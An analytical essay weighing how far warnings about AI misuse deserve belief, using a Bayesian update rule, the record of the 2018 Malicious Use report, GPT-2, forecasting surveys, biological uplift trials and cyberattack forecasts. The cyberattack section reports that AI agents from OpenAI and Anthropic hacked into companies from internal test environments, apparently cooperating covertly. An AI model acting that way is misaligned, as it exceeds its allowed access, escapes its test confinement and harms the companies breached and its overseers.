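Probability theory has a rule for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Applied to warnings, it is:

odds after the warning = odds before it × (chance of the warning if the harm is coming ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The fraction in brackets measures how informative the warning is. If experts are four times as likely to warn of a harm when it is coming as when it isn't, a warning multiplies the odds of that harm by four.

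Suppose people could imagine 1,000 misuses of AI, and 100 of them will become real problems within ten years. Experts warn of 80 of those 100 (80%) and 180 of the other 900 (20%). Of their 260 warnings, 80 are right, so a misuse they warn of has a 31% chance of becoming a real problem. The rule gives the same answer. The initial odds of 1 to 9, multiplied by 80% ÷ 20%, become 4 to 9, or 4 chances in 13.

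The result depends heavily on how often experts warn of harms that never come. The table varies only that rate.

| Share of harms that never come that experts warn of | A warning multiplies the odds by | Chance of the harm after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 64% |
| 10% | 8 | 47% |
| 20% | 4 | 31% |
| 40% | 2 | 18% |
| 80% | 1 | 10% |

In the last row experts warn of everything equally often, and their warnings carry no information.

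Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. To find out, a researcher would need a list of harms that people could have worried about but that never happened, including those nobody wrote down. The 80% is also a guess, and probably too high, since experts missed sexual deepfakes. If experts warn of 40% of the harms that are coming and 20% of those that never happen, a warning doubles the odds that the harm will happen.

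The 17 out of 23 is not a substitute for either figure. It is the share of one set of harms that occurred in the 10 to 18 years after the warnings. Many of those harms were likely from the start, because fraudsters, stalkers and spies already had motive and experience. A harm that starts at a 1% probability rises only to about 4% after the same fourfold update.

Repeated warnings are also easy to overcount. Two independent warnings that each multiply the odds by four would raise a 10% probability to 64%. If the second comes from people who sat on the first panel or read its report, it adds little, and the probability stays near the 31% justified by the first warning alone.

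### A second set of warnings, from 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is a useful comparison because it was more systematic than any warning from before 2016. Its 26 authors came from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere, and built on a February 2017 workshop in Oxford. They considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or was plausible within five years. They described 19 kinds of misuse, some illustrated with a short story. In one story, a cleaning robot joins a ministry's own robots, cleans until it recognises the finance minister, and then explodes.

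Brundage and colleagues wrote that their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts", so holding them to a five-year window is a strict test. The table covers seven claims whose outcomes are reasonably clear.

| Claim in February 2018 | Early documented case | Years after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| States will automate surveillance to suppress dissent | Xinjiang, 2017 | Already in use |
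| Fake video will show state leaders saying things they never said | President Zelenskyy "surrendering", March 2022 | 4 |
| An impostor will appear in a video chat | Arup, January 2024 | Just under 6 |
| AI will write tailored phishing messages | State hackers, disclosed February 2024 | 6 |
| AI will do more of the work of hacking | Extortion and espionage, summer 2025 | About 7½ |
| AI will find new software flaws for attackers | Criminals' zero-day, May 2026 | Just over 8 |
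| Terrorists will send bombs in AI-steered vehicles | None known | No value |

Only one new kind of misuse in the table had a case within the five years, and that case was a crude fake. Four more kinds had cases between 2024 and 2026. The table makes the paper's record look better than it is, because several of its other scenarios, such as crowds of bots that overload a website by imitating human visitors, have no well-documented malicious case. Still, as with the older warnings, the list of acts was good, but people carried them out later than predicted.

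The list also omitted biological weapons and sexual deepfakes, although the first deepfake videos had been in the news for two months. Brundage and colleagues did write that people would invent misuses they had not foreseen.

Brundage and colleagues also cited a dated forecast by practitioners, which is rare in this field. In a 2017 survey of attendees at Black Hat, a large security conference, 62% believed that someone would use AI for attacks within 12 months. In early 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented case. The first good evidence appeared in February 2024, more than six years after the survey. Some earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed, but on the public record most respondents were years too early.

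### OpenAI and GPT-2

A year later, in February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version of it. The company warned that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

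OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Withholding the model can't fully explain the lack of strong evidence, because two Brown University researchers had built and published their own copy in August, for about $50,000 in computing. In October a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used GPT-2 to send about 1,000 comments to a government consultation on healthcare, and people could not tell them from human ones. He then withdrew them. So misuse was possible in 2019, but few people seem to have tried it.

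OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm for that model, but it proved right about language models about four years later, when a network of more than a thousand Twitter accounts used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency sites. People who remember only the false alarm tend to dismiss later warnings from AI companies. Others remember only the later misuse and give OpenAI credit for foresight about a model that did little harm. The warning also wasn't independent of the 2018 list, because Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei worked on both.

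### Who does the grading?

In 1999, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009. In 2010 he graded 147 of them and found 86% correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, later divided the predictions into 172 statements and gave them to volunteers, who judged fewer than half true or weakly true. Another group of volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 and found more than half plainly false. His predictions were less accurate further ahead, as expected, but the gap between his own grades and the volunteers' is more striking. Any score for the early misuse warnings, including the one in this report, depends on who decides what counts as a case.

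Benaich's review is also self-graded, but under stricter conditions. Each forecast names an event or a threshold that someone can check within about a year. The State of AI Report says it never edits the wording afterwards and publishes a reason for every verdict. Its 69 graded forecasts include 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. With half credit for partial hits, the forecasts score 57%.

The early misuse warnings also score 57% on that formula, but they had at least ten years to come true. With a one-year deadline, hardly any would have passed, since only the warning about election bots, which were already in use, was followed by a case within a year.

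The State of AI Report's errors resemble those in the early misuse warnings. Many of its misses came true after the deadline, including a 2018 prediction that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the trade war between the United States and China. Others described the right trend but named the wrong company, much as the New York Times expected criminals to misuse smartphone data, but governments and data brokers did so on a larger scale. Its forecasts up to 2024 did best on what AI companies would do (75% with half credit) and worst on geopolitics and investment (38%).

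### Forecasts with numbers attached

Forecasts that include probabilities can also be used to check whether people were too confident or too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. Some were specialists in risks such as pandemics and AI, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

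Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both badly underestimated AI. On average, experts had given a 25% chance to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and superforecasters had given 10%. The largest surprise was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. But the participants overestimated green technology, so they weren't cautious about all new inventions.

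The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. People who did well on the short-run questions did not lean toward either optimism or pessimism about long-run catastrophe, so the Forecasting Research Institute found little basis for trusting either the optimists or the pessimists more.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey in which 421 people had forecast what AI would do in 2025. Most were early in their careers, and they expected very rapid progress. Half predicted that machines would be better than people at every task by 2030.

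| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

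Even this group underestimated how good AI would become at hacking. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and chemical risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. But that rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and the company called the step precautionary and said that it lacked definitive evidence.

### Biological weapons

The early warnings and the 2018 scenarios left out biological weapons, which are now among the most prominent concerns. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced a review by more than 100 experts, led by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The misuses it covers include biological and chemical weapons, fraud, manipulation and cyberattack.

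No AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known, so the evidence comes from tests. OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, did better than 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. During 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon, which is a much weaker statement than a finding that they would.

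In a survey published in July 2025, 46 biologists and biosecurity experts estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 already had.

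The warning therefore met its own test about five years early. Active Site, a non-profit, then ran a laboratory trial that produced a very different result. It gave 153 novices eight weeks and all the materials to attempt three tasks involved in rebuilding a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use. All of them had the internet, and half also had several AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. About four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the other group.

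Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, had asked 77 people to predict this result. The median forecast for the group with AI was 27%, five times too high. Superforecasters expected 16% and virologists 40%. The virologists knew the most about the laboratory work and were the furthest off, but the groups were small and the differences could be due to chance.

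Experts thus predicted too late a date for the test score and too early a date for practical help. Answering questions about an experiment is different from doing one, and novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The same gap separated demonstrations from crimes in the earlier record.

After the trial, the median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2% among forecasters who answered a second survey. By the update rule, they were in effect treating the result as one and a half times as likely if no outbreak was coming as if one was. That seems reasonable for one trial of mid-2025 models with so few successes. They said their estimate would be 0.7% if a repeat found that AI raised the success rate fivefold.

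The first survey's experts had said the risk would be 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. AI had done that by the time Parry and colleagues asked a similar group, but this group's starting figure was still 0.3%. Either the second group thought the virology test mattered less, or people change their minds less than they say they will. Both surveys leave doubt about how far to trust any of these small percentages.

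The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may be the more dangerous users. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese sect with scientists among its members, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 and killed nobody. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had sent them. In a test that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic attack better with AI than with the internet alone, although no plan was fully workable. Nobody seems to have published a trial of what experts can do with AI in the laboratory.

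Even a low probability matters when the harm is so large. A 0.3% yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people amounts to an average of 300 deaths a year, and a 1.5% risk amounts to 1,500. These estimates include accidental leaks from laboratories, so the share due to misuse is smaller. But an epidemic could kill far more than 100,000 people.

### Cyberattack

Attackers already use AI, so readers learn little from warnings that they will. Some of today's warnings add a claim about autonomy. When Bengio's group finished its review, nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish without human help. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by August 2026 agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from internal test environments. These incidents weren't misuse, but they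 show that AI agents have the skill, so warnings that criminals will run largely autonomous attacks now start with a high probability of being right.

Other warnings concern severity, such as the British cybersecurity agency's forecast that AI malware is likely to hit infrastructure by 2028. Such warnings start with moderate odds of coming true. In December 2015, hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian military intelligence cut power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours, with no known help from AI. The equipment that runs a power station differs from an office network, and the attackers had prepared for months. AI could shorten that preparation, though the Swiss break-ins of 2026 caused no major disruption.

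This forecast is easier to use than most of the older warnings because it has a date. If 2028 passes without such an attack, either the agency was wrong or its defences worked, and outsiders can at least debate which explanation is right.

### The case for more weight

Bengio argues that AI's abilities are improving faster than the safeguards against their misuse. The forecasting records support the first half of that claim, since even enthusiasts have underestimated several important results. The old delays also probably no longer apply, because a criminal no longer needs a purpose-built program for each misuse, only an idea and access to a general model.

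The evidence that lags have become shorter is weaker than it looks. The 2009 warning about intelligent malware took almost 16 years to come true, and the similar one from 2018 took about seven and a half. Both lags are measured to the same crimes, so the later warning necessarily has the shorter lag. Recent warnings also bias the comparison, because any warning from 2024 that has already come true must have done so within three years, and those that will take longer can't be counted yet.

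A fairer measure is the time from a tool's release to its first serious misuse. Voice-cloning services appeared in 2017, and the first reported theft using a cloned voice followed about two years later. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and a criminal was using it for extortion by that summer. These few cases don't establish that misuse is accelerating, especially since people misused deepfake software from its first weeks in 2017. The nature of general models is a stronger reason than these dates to expect faster misuse.

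### The case for less

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton researchers who examined political deepfakes, argue the opposing view in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades because institutions and businesses adopt new methods slowly. To counter misuse, they would rely mainly on defences outside the model. An email provider can block a phishing message whether a person or an AI wrote it, but a model asked to write a polite business email often has no information about what the email is for.

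Much of the record supports skepticism about today's warnings. Fakes have not measurably changed who won an election, complaints that mention AI account for a small share of reported fraud losses, and the novices in the laboratory did no better with AI than without it. If past warnings exaggerated the damage, the next one probably does too.

The weaker part of this case is the idea that society will simply adapt. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) agree that societies usually adjust to new technologies, but say this tends to take planning. For example, speed limits and safety campaigns, as well as more careful walking, have helped reduce pedestrian deaths on British roads. For phishing, Bernardi and colleagues suggest making staff contact details harder to find, training staff to spot fakes, and limiting what a thief can do with stolen files. They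 want such measures to complement restrictions on AI models, not replace them. But people will pay for these measures only if they first believe a warning.

Adaptation also needs time between the first case and the worst one. Banks and their customers can learn from the first hundred voice frauds. Victims of nudification tools had less protection, because the harm spread within months and the European ban took nine years. An epidemic might leave no time to learn. Kapoor and Narayanan's view is therefore more convincing for harms that come in many small cases than for a single catastrophe.

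The downsides of acting early also look modest for biological weapons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They thought the risk would fall to 0.4% with both better protection against users who trick a model into ignoring its safeguards and a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These figures are opinions, and nobody has tested the measures against a real attacker. But DNA screening would also hinder an attacker who doesn't use AI, so it could be worth having even if the warnings about AI turn out to be wrong.
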